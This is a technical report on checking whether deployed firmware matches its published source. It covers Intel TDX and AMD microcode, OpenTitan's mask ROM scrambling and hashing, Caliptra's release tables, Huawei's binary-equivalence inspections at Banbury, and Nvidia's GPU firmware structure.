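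Publication didn't remove all the serious bugs. When Swidowski and colleagues studied TDX 1.5 in 2025, Microsoft had already reviewed that version with Intel, and the source of its beta had been public since November 2023. Swidowski's team still found five vulnerabilities, including one in the then-latest production release that let a hypervisor completely take over a protected virtual machine. A customer who had rebuilt that release and found a matching hash would have confirmed that the server was running the published code, which contained the vulnerability. Intel says it has fixed all five in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor, so customers need new reference values for those versions.

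None of the three reviews set out to check whether the binaries on Google's servers were built from the source the engineers had read. Other customers can read Intel's corrected source and try to rebuild the binary from it, but for AMD's firmware they have to trust Google's findings and AMD's fixes.

### Microcode and other code that stays closed

Neither company publishes its microcode, the low-level code that carries out a processor's more complicated instructions. Manufacturers correct it with signed updates, which the computer loads each time it starts.

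Both systems rely on microcode for some of their most important functions. SEV's newest version keeps a table showing which virtual machine owns each page of memory. According to Cohen and colleagues, AMD's microcode checks this table on memory writes and stops the hypervisor from writing to a customer's private pages. The SEV firmware helps manage the table, but someone who had reviewed and rebuilt all of that firmware would still rely on closed microcode to enforce page ownership.

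Intel's microcode updates contain a component called MCHECK, which checks that the untrusted start-up firmware has configured memory correctly for TDX. Aktas and colleagues warned that a flaw in MCHECK could compromise everything that starts after it. Intel did not give them MCHECK's source or the rest of the microcode, and they acknowledged that parts of their review were "based on trust". Three years later, Swidowski and colleagues had TDX hardware and newer source code, but MCHECK was still unavailable. They described it as undocumented, closed source and complex.

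AMD keeps more of the layers beneath its firmware closed than Intel does. It hasn't published the source of its microcode, the PSP's boot ROM and boot loader, or the AGESA modules that set up memory, which openSIL won't replace. Intel has published the source of both loaders that start the TDX module.

Publishing MCHECK's source would let more people look for bugs in it, but wouldn't by itself let them verify the code in their processors. Intel encrypts the microcode updates that contain MCHECK, so anyone rebuilding it would also need an unencrypted copy and a way to confirm that the encrypted update contains the same code.

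## OpenTitan and Caliptra: rebuilding code that is fixed in silicon

AMD doesn't publish the boot ROM of its security processor, so outsiders can't check the first code that runs there. OpenTitan is a root of trust whose first code anyone can read and compile. Its developers also publish the design of Earl Grey, the chip that runs this code.

Google has worked on OpenTitan with several partners for about seven years, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains it. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip maker, had started making the production version by February 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). Chromebooks with the chip were on sale by 4 March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Google was then still preparing the chip for its data centres and expected to deploy it there later that year, a plan lowRISC (2026)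 repeated. Neither organisation appears to have announced that deployment since.

The first code an OpenTitan chip runs is in a mask ROM, fixed in the chip's metal layers. Nobody can change it after manufacture, so a fault in the build stays in every chip made from that design. But if the ROM were shown to match its source, that result would hold for the life of those chips, whereas Intel's customers have to rebuild the TDX module after every update.

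### Fixing the tools and removing identifiers

OpenTitan's developers compile their software with Bazel, a build tool from Google. According to an older version of OpenTitan's *Bazel Notes*, Bazel downloads compilers and libraries itself, and the developers try to tie each download to a specific hash. A rebuilder who starts from the same version of the repository should therefore get the same tools, and doesn't need a licence like the one for Cadence's compiler. The one exception described in the notes is the Rust compiler, which used whatever linker it found on the developer's computer. The ROM's source files are in C, so this may affect only OpenTitan's other software.

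Linkers can also add a build-id, which helps developers find the right debugging file for a program. It is usually a hash of the linker's output, including debugging information, so it can make binaries differ, as the stored hash of the `.elf` file did in Espressif's images. Francis's patch *[meson] Ensure we don't include a build-id in the ROM* kept the build-id out of OpenTitan's ROM, after an earlier patch had removed it from the project's other programs.

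An early script in OpenTitan's repository put a build date in the ROM's metadata. The current ROM instead contains 64 bits of a commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the source. According to OpenTitan's *chip_info.h*, people can use this value to "reproduce the ROM binary". Software that runs later can read it from a fixed place near the end of the ROM. Azure's customers, by contrast, couldn't read the TDX module's build parameters from inside a virtual machine.

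Storing the commit hash makes the build stricter than it needs to be, because even a commit that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation produces a different ROM.

### From C code to the bits in the metal

The bits in the finished ROM look nothing like the compiler's output. Swarbrick, in *[rom_ctrl] A script to scramble a ROM image*, introduced the program that converts one into the other, and a later change added the hash. With the scrambling of the current design, the process is as follows:

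1. The compiler produces an `.elf` file of 32-bit words.
2. The script fills the unused part of the ROM with pseudo-random data.
3. It adds seven error-correction bits to each word, which makes 39 bits.
4. It scrambles each word with a keystream, a series of bits that depends on a fixed key and on the word's address. It also moves the word to a different address.
5. It calculates a hash of the contents and stores it, unscrambled, in the top eight words.

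The padding in the second step is reproducible only if the rebuilder's random number generator starts from the same seed as the manufacturer's.

Scrambling makes it harder for an attacker to alter a chip's ROM, whose regular structure would otherwise be an easy target. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* illustrates how scrambling changes addresses with a simplified rule that reverses an address's digits, so the word for address 12 is stored at address 21. When the processor reads a word, a circuit called the ROM controller works out where it is stored, calculates the same keystream that was used to scramble it and uses that to recover the original bits.

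The scrambling key and a second value, the nonce, are constants in the chip's design. OpenTitan's developers assume these constants are hard to recover from a chip but don't consider them secret, so a manufacturer could publish them without breaking the project's security assumptions.

The rebuilder also needs the right version of the script. Earlier designs also substituted and rearranged the bits within each word. OpenTitan's *Earlgrey PROD M2*, a list of changes from April 2024, includes removing this step in preparation for production. An older script would therefore produce the wrong image for the production chip, even with the right source and constants.

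### What the hash covers

To software, Earl Grey's ROM holds 32 KiB (32,768 bytes), or 8,192 four-byte words. The top eight words contain the expected hash, and the chip hashes the other 8,184. Each word is stored as 39 bits, which the chip pads with a zero bit to make five bytes, so the hash input is 8,184 × 5 = 40,920 bytes.

These are almost certainly the scrambled words. The script in Swarbrick's *[rom_ctrl] Add cSHAKE hash to generated ROM images* takes the words in their original order but hashes them in scrambled form. The hardware must do the same, or its result would not match the stored hash. OpenTitan's developers could have changed both the script and the hardware before production, but their April 2024 list includes no such change, and in the current documentation the chip still hashes the 39-bit words it reads from the ROM.

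The same code therefore has a different hash in a chip with different scrambling constants. Without those constants, an outsider who has the right source and compiler still can't calculate the hash the chip should produce.

OpenTitan's documents differ on how many bytes each word is padded to. *Hardware Interfaces*, which covers the current design, gives five. Swarbrick's early script and a 2024 version of *Theory of Operation* used eight. The documentation for Earl Grey 1.0.0, which the *ROM Controller Technical Specification* lists as taped out (sent to the factory), also specifies 64-bit (eight-byte) words. Using eight bytes instead of five would make the input 65,472 bytes long and change the hash.

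The older descriptions may be out of date, so a rebuilder should use the script from the commit that produced the ROM and check the published circuit design if the result still doesn't match.

### What the chip does with the hash

The chip checks its ROM before its processor runs any code:

1. The ROM controller reads every word except the top eight and sends them to a hashing circuit. This calculates a 256-bit hash with cSHAKE, a relative of the SHA-3 hash function.
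2. The controller compares the result with the expected hash and reports to the power manager, which can refuse to start the chip if they differ.
3. The controller also sends the calculated hash to the key manager, which includes it when it derives the CreatorRootKey. This is the first in the chain of keys that the chip uses for attestation.

The comparison in the second step is only a modest safeguard, since someone who can alter the ROM code might also be able to alter the expected hash. The third step is much harder to bypass, because if an attacker changes the ROM, the chip may still work, but it will have the wrong root key and can't pass attestation as the original chip.

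This reveals changes made after the manufacturer has registered the chip's keys, but not a ROM that was wrong from the start. If the factory had used code that differed from the published source, the root key would have included that code's hash from the first day, and attestation would work normally.

To check that the ROM matches its source, someone has to rebuild it and compare the result with the ROM in the chip. The comparison is fairly easy because software can read the calculated hash from eight registers, according to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*.

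### Matching a production chip

| What the outsider needs | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| Exact commit | 64 bits of its hash are in the ROM |
| Toolchain | Bazel downloads the versions that the commit specifies |
| Scrambling constants | in the public design, unless the manufacturer changed them |
| Manufacturer's public keys | in one-time-programmable memory, no longer in the ROM |
| One-time-programmable settings | on the chip; they affect what the ROM does but not its contents |
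| ROM patches | in fuses, in a version for larger processors |

The constants are the most doubtful item. OpenTitan's *Design-related Tooling Scripts* says that the project's tools generate some of the design's random constants from a seed that the user can override. If Nuvoton or Google overrode the seed for the ROM's constants, the values in the public repository won't give the right hash.

OpenTitan's test program *rom_e2e_self_hash_test.c* makes it possible to compare the code without these constants. It reads the ROM through the controller, which removes the scrambling, and calculates an ordinary SHA-256 hash. Its source contains the expected hashes for silicon, a simulator and an FPGA test board. It also gives the command for building the ROM and calculating all three hashes, so outsiders can check them.

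This hash covers the first 32,640 bytes and leaves out the 12-byte record that contains the commit hash. The expected hash is part of the source code, so if the record were included, entering a new expected hash would change the commit hash, which would change the ROM and make the new value wrong.

The published silicon hash comes from the current development version, and OpenTitan's developers don't identify it as the hash of Nuvoton's ROM. They write in a note in the program that they still need to add checks for the values expected in the released binary. Google and Nuvoton don't seem to have published a reference hash for the production ROM or confirmed which constants the chip uses. No outsider appears to have published a comparison with a production chip.

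Anyone who wants to make this comparison has to run their own program on the chip. OpenTitan supports ownership transfer, which lets a new owner take control of the chip's software. Google didn't say in its announcement whether Chromebook buyers can use this feature.

The program would also have to rely on the ROM controller, because a manufacturer that had altered the circuit could make it return the expected contents and hash. An inspector could avoid this by opening a chip and photographing its metal layers, but the photographs would show scrambled words in a scrambled order, so the inspector would still need the constants. Physical readout also destroys the chip, so it is suitable only for checking a sample.

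### Keys, settings and later boot stages

OpenTitan's ROM originally contained the public keys for verifying the software that runs after it. Before production, the developers moved these keys to one-time-programmable memory (OTP), a small on-chip store for keys and settings that the manufacturer writes once. This helps rebuilders, because the ROM no longer depends on whose keys the manufacturer chose. But two chips with identical ROMs can now accept software from different companies, so a matching ROM is weaker evidence of what a chip will run.

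An outsider therefore also needs to know the keys in OTP. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that the manufacturer also stores a SHA-256 hash of all the key slots, which the ROM must check before it uses any key. If the manufacturer published the keys and this hash, outsiders could compare a single value for the whole set.

The next program is ROM_EXT, an extension to the ROM stored in rewritable flash memory. The owner's software comes after it. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*, the ROM verifies this code with ECDSA signatures, which are in common use today, and SLH-DSA signatures, which should also resist attacks by quantum computers.

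Each image starts with the signature field, and the signed part follows, so a rebuilder can easily separate the two. Images can also contain usage constraints, such as the identity of the one chip that may run them. When the ROM checks the signature, it reads the actual values from the chip and includes them in the hash. If a manufacturer tied every image to a particular chip, each chip would have a different file, although the program inside would be the same.

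OTP settings also affect attestation. Osorio's *[mask_rom] Add ROM_EXT measurement to the keymgr* added a setting that determines how ROM_EXT is measured into the attestation keys. If the setting is on, the ROM supplies the hash of ROM_EXT directly, but if it is off, ROM_EXT receives its own hash and must combine it with the next program's measurement. A verifier who rebuilt both programs perfectly but assumed the wrong setting would calculate the wrong reference value.

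### Patching a ROM that can't change

Manufacturers can't change a mask ROM, but they can make a chip run other instructions in its place. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes this for a version of OpenTitan that companies build into larger processors. That version has two ROMs. The base ROM is the same in every such chip and can't be patched. The second ROM contains start-up steps for a particular processor, such as setting its clocks, so its code is newer and more likely to have mistakes.

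The processor's manufacturer writes a patch into fuses, usually at the factory. A patch contains the replacement code, a signature and a table with room for 32 locations in the second ROM. At start-up, the base ROM verifies the signature and copies the replacement code into working memory. When the processor later fetches an instruction from a patched location, a circuit supplies the replacement. In one of the proposal's examples, an instruction in the ROM adds 10 to a number, but the patched chip adds 11.

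The patch doesn't change the ROM's contents, so the ROM's hash stays the same. Someone who reproduced both ROMs exactly could still be wrong about what the chip runs if they didn't have the patch. Replacement code is a few bytes to a few kilobytes long, so it would be easy to publish. The proposal recommends open-source code for the second ROM, even where it is specific to one company, but each company would have to follow that recommendation.

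Google's Chromebook chip has its own flash memory, so developers can use ROM_EXT for code that may need correcting. The chip therefore doesn't need a second ROM of this kind.

### Closed tools for the test versions

Developers test OpenTitan on FPGAs, chips whose circuits they can rearrange by loading a file called a bitstream. They produce the bitstream from OpenTitan's published design with Vivado, a closed-source program from AMD. The titles of changes in OpenTitan's repository indicate that the project runs Vivado on its own machines and, elsewhere, leaves out the parts that depend on it. As with Cadence's compiler, outsiders can't easily tell whether Vivado's output contains anything that isn't in the source.

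According to OpenTitan's *FPGA Bitstreams*, developers can test a new ROM without building a new bitstream, by starting from a base bitstream and replacing the contents of the ROM and OTP through a special loader on the FPGA. A tester can therefore compile the ROM with open tools and run it on a board without using Vivado, but the base bitstream is still an opaque binary to them.

One way to avoid the blob is to simulate the published design on an ordinary computer with the open-source program Verilator. OpenTitan's developers warn that building the simulation is slow.

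Either kind of test reveals little about Nuvoton's chip. The developers compile a separate ROM for the FPGA, whose hash differs from that of the silicon ROM. Some test versions also use what the developers call fake keys, which are in the public repository, so anyone can sign software with them.

### Caliptra's firmware and who signs it

The first OpenTitan product is a separate chip, whereas Caliptra is a root of trust that companies build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. Caliptra reuses circuits from OpenTitan. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia develop it through CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation organisation for open-source hardware. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025.

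Caliptra has three pieces of code: a ROM, a small program called the first mutable code, and the runtime firmware. CHIPS Alliance publishes official versions of all three. The company that makes the processor puts the ROM into its silicon and decides whose firmware the ROM will accept. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a specification of the ROM, the manufacturer does this by storing a hash of its public keys in the processor's fuses. If the keys in a firmware file don't match this hash, the ROM refuses to start the firmware. The file also has room for the keys and signature of the processor's owner, which might be a cloud company.

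CHIPS Alliance therefore controls the official source, while each manufacturer controls what its own processors run.

The file format includes a table of contents with the full commit hash and a SHA-384 hash of each program. The manufacturer signs only a short header, which contains a hash of this table. A rebuilder can therefore compile the two programs and compare their hashes with those in the table, without having to remove signatures embedded in the code.

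Hashing the complete file would be less useful, because two manufacturers can ship identical Caliptra code in files with different hashes. The file contains the manufacturer's and owner's keys and signatures, and its header has fields where both can set the start and end dates of certificates.

### The list of official Caliptra releases

In April 2026, Caliptra's developers added tables to their repository with the commit and hashes of every official ROM and firmware release. For firmware, *Add release history tables and ci-tools/release/release_info.py* (swenson, 2026) includes the hashes of the individual programs but not the hash of the whole file. For each ROM, the tables give a SHA-256 hash stored inside the ROM and a SHA-384 hash of the complete binary. Each ROM has two variants, with and without logging, so a verifier has to know which one the manufacturer chose.

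These tables provide what OpenTitan's production chip seems to lack, an official list of reference values.

The tool that generates the tables downloads each published ROM and recalculates the SHA-256 hash stored inside it. This would catch a damaged file, but it wouldn't show that the ROM came from the source, because somebody who altered the ROM could also store a matching hash. If a release has no published binary, as with ROM version 1.0.3, the tool can retrieve the source and compile it with Caliptra's own build program. An independent rebuild of the other releases would be a stronger test than recalculating their hashes.

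A customer who knows only a processor's firmware version may not be able to tell which ROM it has. CHIPS Alliance lists versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 of the ROM as compatible with version 1.2 of the firmware, depending on the hardware.

### What the processor's maker adds

An exact rebuild of Caliptra's official code does not cover all the code that runs before the main processor starts. In newer designs, Caliptra works with a second small processor, the MCU, which has its own ROM. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification*, this ROM passes settings from the fuses to Caliptra, prepares the connection for loading firmware and then starts the MCU's firmware. It can also perform any early start-up steps that a particular processor needs.

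CHIPS Alliance supplies a reference version of the MCU's ROM, and manufacturers can add their own code. An outsider can reproduce the additions only if the manufacturer publishes them.

The manufacturer also sets the fuses, one of which turns off the check that stops a processor from accepting outdated firmware. Two processors could contain the same official ROM and current firmware, yet only one would reject an old version with a known vulnerability. Customers would need to know the fuse settings to tell them apart.

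A customer can't be sure that the manufacturer used the official ROM unchanged, either. Caliptra's ROM takes the first measurements of the firmware, so an altered ROM could load one program and report the hash of another. An inspector who could read the ROM directly from a sample of processors could check it against the published hashes, but a cloud customer who only receives attestation reports has to trust the manufacturer.

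## Huawei equipment in Britain: matching binaries under confidential inspection

Caliptra's developers publish their source code so that anyone can rebuild it, but Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone and internet equipment, kept the source code for its network products confidential. It gave the code to a small group of inspectors at a centre in Banbury, England, who had to look for vulnerabilities and confirm that British networks were running the same code. The centre opened in November 2010 and took about seven years to match a single product's binary to its source code.

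### Who ran the centre

Huawei's British subsidiary owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and Huawei paid for it. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, supervised HCSEC's work, at first directly and later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC made the final decision on which products HCSEC examined.

In 2014, the government added an Oversight Board, chaired by the official who later became the NCSC's first head. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and network operators such as BT and Vodafone. The board's annual reports, published from 2015 to 2021, are the main public evidence about the centre. Its members agreed the reports unanimously, so Huawei's executives accepted the criticisms in them.

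The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* describes how Huawei and GCHQ jointly chose a new director for the centre in 2015. Huawei drafted the job description, GCHQ agreed to it, and together they picked three candidates to interview. A GCHQ official chaired the panel, which included Huawei's head of cyber security, and Huawei then ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and recruits worked under escort for about six months while they waited for it. This made hiring difficult, and of the 359 people who applied between April and December 2015, only eight appear to have joined. The centre had 30 staff in early 2016 and 39 at the end of 2019.

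The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and found some lapses but no major concerns. In 2019, three of the centre's reports, all on low-impact issues, reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators had formally received them, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of a request and hardware within 12 weeks. In 2019, it delivered three of 27 software requests late. By November 2018, the staff had moved to a larger building with room for working copies of several operators' networks. Huawei's headquarters approved this building to hold all of the company's source code.

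### Equivalent, but not necessarily identical

The centre called its goal binary equivalence. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report defines this as building a product from source at the centre and getting a binary equivalent to the one Huawei released, though "not necessarily identical". The NCSC expected any differences to be easy to explain.

This is a weaker requirement than a reproducible build, and closer to the accountable builds that some Java developers settle for. It suited inspectors who had both the source and the build environment. If two binaries differed because of a date, they could find the line of code responsible and decide it was harmless. But nobody outside the arrangement could repeat that judgement, because the board's reports give the number of builds that passed but don't list the differences the inspectors accepted.

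### The missing source code

The centre first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed because it didn't have all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending to Banbury only the source code for features that British operators had bought. The inspectors could read this code but couldn't build the product from it.

In December 2016, Huawei promised to supply the full source code and build environments and to deliver binary equivalence for all products. By December 2017, three months early, it had sent all the code again. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. British operators were presumably already using equipment that contained some of the extra code. Someone reading the earlier packages might never have noticed that code was missing, but rebuilding the binaries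 requires every file.

Having the full source code wasn't enough to reproduce the builds either. At the request of the NCSC and the centre, Huawei's developers analysed four products from different parts of the company: a broadband head end, which connects customers' lines to the operator's network, and products from the 4G radio, 4G core network and optical transmission ranges. The same underlying faults prevented reproducible builds across these product lines. After a great deal of work, Huawei and the centre could build one product, the broadband head end, repeatably from source to the released version.

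No British operator could install the version whose binary the centre had matched, because it depended on other versions that their networks couldn't accommodate.

In 2018, the board still expected the other three products to be ready by mid-year and all remaining products by mid-2020. Huawei delivered new binaries for the three and marked them as released, but the centre had not finished checking them by the end of 2018. It was just starting on the core network product and had put off the optical one until 2019.

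### Faults in Huawei's build process

By then, Huawei's developers were doing most of the manual work, and the centre was checking the results. The developers kept producing files that nobody expected, so the inspectors looked for the underlying causes. The HCSEC Oversight Board listed these in 2019:

- Huawei compiled its software in virtual machines that weren't clean when a build started. Many contained files from earlier builds and source code, some of it irrelevant.
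- Some build environments had several installations of the same tool, and many tools were long out of support. Some compilers were non-deterministic, and some changed their optimisations according to environment variables.
- Different teams managed their source code in different ways. Two components with the same version number could differ significantly, and some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.
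- Some components depended on each other in a circle.

A file left over from an earlier build can end up in the new binary, so someone rebuilding on a clean machine won't get the same result. If version numbers are unreliable, a list of them doesn't identify the source code. Circular dependencies can mean that a component won't compile without an already compiled copy of another.

These faults came from the way the whole company developed software, so one patch could not fix them as it could a stray timestamp. The centre and the NCSC agreed that effort would be better spent redesigning the build process from scratch than continuing to match individual products. The government had first demanded better control of source code and build tools in 2010. The centre described many of the same faults in a 2016 report, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time.

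### Eight product builds

Progress was faster in 2019. Huawei simplified the build process for specific products used in Britain, and by the end of the year the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight product builds. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for every official version of its products for network operators sold in Britain from December 2020.

The NCSC had wanted binary equivalence to be a routine result of an automated build. The HCSEC Oversight Board called Huawei's work on it "a bespoke project" in 2020, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would sustain it. A team can get one version to match by tidying up its build by hand, but may have to repeat much of that work for the next version.

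The last published report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, again gives a figure of eight product builds, this time for 2020. Some or all of these may have been among the previous year's eight, so the total could be anywhere from eight to 16. The report covers events up to December 2020, which was too early to show whether Huawei would keep its promise.

Even 16 would probably have been a small share of what was in use. The centre completed 81 product evaluations in 2018 and 2019 alone. In 2019, Britain's four mobile operators also had five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them. Huawei said that these all came from one product line, but the patches were so large that the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately. A match for one operator's base station therefore didn't show that another's would match.

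### Bad code can match too

The HCSEC Oversight Board acknowledged that a matching binary gave no assurance of quality or security, and the centre found many problems that a perfect rebuild would have reproduced.

Huawei's 4G base station software used old components. An earlier release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to be vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

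Huawei's coding rules required developers to use safe functions for copying memory, but in some source files, a line near the top redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one. A reviewer who missed that line would have thought the code followed the rules. In the compiled binary for one circuit board in the base station, the inspectors also found more than 600 direct calls to unsafe memory-copying functions, about 11% of all direct calls to memory-copying functions.

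Many products also ran on another company's old operating system, whose mainstream support was due to end in 2020. All programs on it shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could compromise the rest. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter still to fix.

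The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Poor engineering also explains some of the difficulty in matching builds. If a company doesn't know exactly which components went into a binary, it can't reliably rebuild the binary or tell which other products need the same security fix.

### What the board was prepared to assure

| Report | Binary equivalence | Board's conclusion |
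|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | none shown | risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2018 | one product | limited assurance |
| 2019 | one product, three others unfinished | limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2020 | eight builds | limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | eight builds supplied during 2020 | no overall improvement in quality, better assurance expected under a new law |

The favourable conclusion in the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2017 report is hard to defend in hindsight. Huawei had admitted by then that the centre needed more code, and nobody had shown that the code it did have matched the software running on the networks. The board changed its position in 2018, saying it could offer only limited assurance until inspectors could trace the source code they examined to the binaries operators used.

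Matching eight builds gave the board confidence that the centre had inspected those products. It didn't change the board's overall conclusion in 2020, because the inspections had found serious defects and the NCSC saw no evidence of lasting improvement.

"Limited assurance" was a judgement about managing risks in the long term. The board said it was not claiming that British networks had become more vulnerable. It could offer even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects in the installed equipment fairly well, so the NCSC could tell Huawei how to fix particular products in an emergency.

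### Huawei's response and the $2 billion

After the 2018 report, a Huawei spokesman quoted in ISPreview's *Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei* (2018) thanked the board for its feedback and promised to address the issues. Huawei later accepted the criticism of its software engineering and said it would spend $2 billion over five years on improving that engineering throughout the company.

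The HCSEC Oversight Board described the $2 billion as "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It added that similar promises, starting with a Huawei white paper in 2012, had brought no discernible improvement. In September 2018, the board had asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei received extensions of one week and then four weeks, but the NCSC and the operators still found its plan unacceptable. A year later, the NCSC had not seen a credible plan for the $2 billion either.

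The figure is a poor guide to what reproducible builds would cost a company of Huawei's size, because it was meant to cover all of Huawei's software engineering and the board never saw a satisfactory breakdown.

The board found "sustained progress" on specific faults from earlier reports, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. In 2021, Huawei emphasised the phrase "sustained progress" and noted that it was the only vendor with such a centre, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad, and the unclear*.

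### Why Huawei opened its code, and what that achieved

Huawei had a strong commercial reason to take part, because the government allowed the company's equipment in British networks only under a plan for managing the risks, and the centre's work was part of that plan. This leverage was limited because operators had already installed large amounts of Huawei equipment and couldn't replace it quickly, and the board had no power over what they bought. Huawei could keep selling in Britain for years without fully meeting a demand the government had made in 2010.

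Huawei's cooperation gave the inspectors access that source code alone couldn't. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei's engineers ran queries on its live development database while NCSC staff watched. The NCSC chose OpenSSL as a test and found that Huawei allowed its developers to use an unmanageable number of versions, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. Huawei's presentation of its official process had not revealed this.

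The work also depended on permanent staff who knew the products. They had to work out why builds failed in a process that the HCSEC Oversight Board called "exceptionally complex and poorly controlled". About 40 people, who also had dozens of other evaluations to complete, took nine years from the centre's opening to match eight builds. That pace should worry anyone who wants to copy the model for AI accelerators, though much of the delay was Huawei's fault, and a company with tidy builds could have gone much faster.

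Huawei also accepted the security risk that British officials could know about a serious flaw in its equipment before Huawei had the details needed to fix it. The centre normally reported vulnerabilities to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was of national significance, however, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain dealt with the problem, as it did in 2019. A company or government that distrusted Britain more might have refused these terms.

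In 2019, the United States put Huawei and its British subsidiary on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. The centre was part of the subsidiary, so the restrictions delayed some of its purchases of testing tools and equipment. On 1 November 2020, Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list although Huawei still owned it indirectly.

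### After the 5G decision

In July 2020, the government decided that operators must remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. The board had no input into the decision. The immediate reason was the tighter export rules that the United States had introduced in May, not the failures to match binaries. The NCSC feared that these rules would prevent it and the centre from providing enough assurance for some products. Huawei had already begun to replace American components with parts from other suppliers, which gave the centre more hardware to analyse.

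The centre stayed open because Huawei's equipment remained in use. TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues* reported that mobile operators could keep using it for another seven years. Broadband providers were also customers. In 2021, the NCSC still considered the centre essential, although it expected operators to submit far fewer new products.

That year, the HCSEC Oversight Board disclosed that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The matter arose from uncertainty about a new telecoms security law, and the board insisted that no contract should limit the NCSC in this way. The board didn't explain the dispute, but Huawei had less to gain from cooperating once it was losing the 5G market.

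The government appears to have published no annual report since June 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that attributed the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary. According to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, work continued at Banbury, but the responsible department wouldn't comment on the decision. Without these reports, outsiders can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise to deliver binary equivalence for every official release from December 2020.

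## GPU and accelerator firmware: Nvidia, AMD and Tenstorrent

Inspectors had Huawei's source code and still needed years to match its binaries. Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computation, doesn't appear to have published source code for any of their firmware. Owners can check that a GPU is running Nvidia-approved firmware, but not which source code it came from. AMD's GPU firmware is closed too. Tenstorrent, a much smaller maker of AI accelerators (chips built for AI computation), publishes the source code for much of its firmware, and anyone can compile that code with free tools.

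### The small processors inside an Nvidia GPU

A GPU contains small processors that run the chip itself, in addition to the arithmetic units that do a customer's calculations. TechSpot reported that Nvidia said at a conference in October 2024 that each of its chips has between 10 and 40 of these processors that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They handle tasks such as video coding, display management and links between chips. The firmware of one GPU could therefore consist of dozens of programs. According to RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, Nvidia began replacing its own older design, Falcon, in 2016.

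Nvidia hasn't published a full list. The most complete outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. They studied the H100, a data-centre GPU from the Hopper generation, by adding logging code to Nvidia's open kernel driver, intercepting calls from Nvidia's closed libraries, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. The table combines their findings with two guides for kernel developers from the Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. A dash marks a value that Nvidia doesn't seem to have documented.

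| Part | Role | Processor | File size | Who signs its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | starts first and checks the GSP's boot program | RISC-V | – | presumably Nvidia |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | sets up the GPU and manages its resources | RISC-V | 39 MB in a 2022 driver | Nvidia |
| SEC2, the security engine | verifies and decrypts incoming data and commands, wipes memory | RISC-V on Hopper | – | presumably Nvidia |
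| Power management unit (PMU) | controls power, and helps to set up older GPUs | Falcon on older GPUs | – | presumably Nvidia |
| Video engines | encode and decode video | RISC-V in newer designs | – | – |
| VBIOS | start-up code and data in a memory chip on the board | runs on the GPU's own controllers | – | presumably Nvidia |
| External root of trust, on some boards | checks the FSP's firmware | Microchip CEC1736 | – | – |
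| InfoROM | stores settings for the individual device | none | – | – |

Gu and colleagues couldn't settle some basic questions, such as which processor performs attestation. Nvidia engineers said in a talk that the FSP does, but Nvidia's patents assign the job to SEC2. Gu and colleagues thought SEC2 was more likely but couldn't see inside the chip to confirm it. They point out that a customer has to trust both processors anyway.

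The start-up sequence on Hopper is better documented, because Linux developers need it to write drivers:

1. When the GPU gets power, the FSP starts from a boot ROM. This ROM checks the FSP's firmware, and so does the external chip on boards that have one.
2. The Linux driver waits for the FSP. It then sends it the memory address of the GSP's first program, along with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature.
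3. The FSP copies the program, checks its signature and starts it.
4. This first program loads the GSP's main firmware, called GSP-RM, checks it and starts it.

The FSP presumably also checks that the public key is one of Nvidia's. Otherwise, anyone could sign a program and send their own key with it.

Every driver update replaces the GSP's files, which come with the driver, while the VBIOS stays in the board's memory until somebody rewrites it. Two GPUs with the same driver may therefore have different firmware. They may also have different InfoROM settings for such things as memory error correction, confidential computing and the links between GPUs. A rebuilder would need to know these settings too, as with OpenTitan's one-time-programmable settings.

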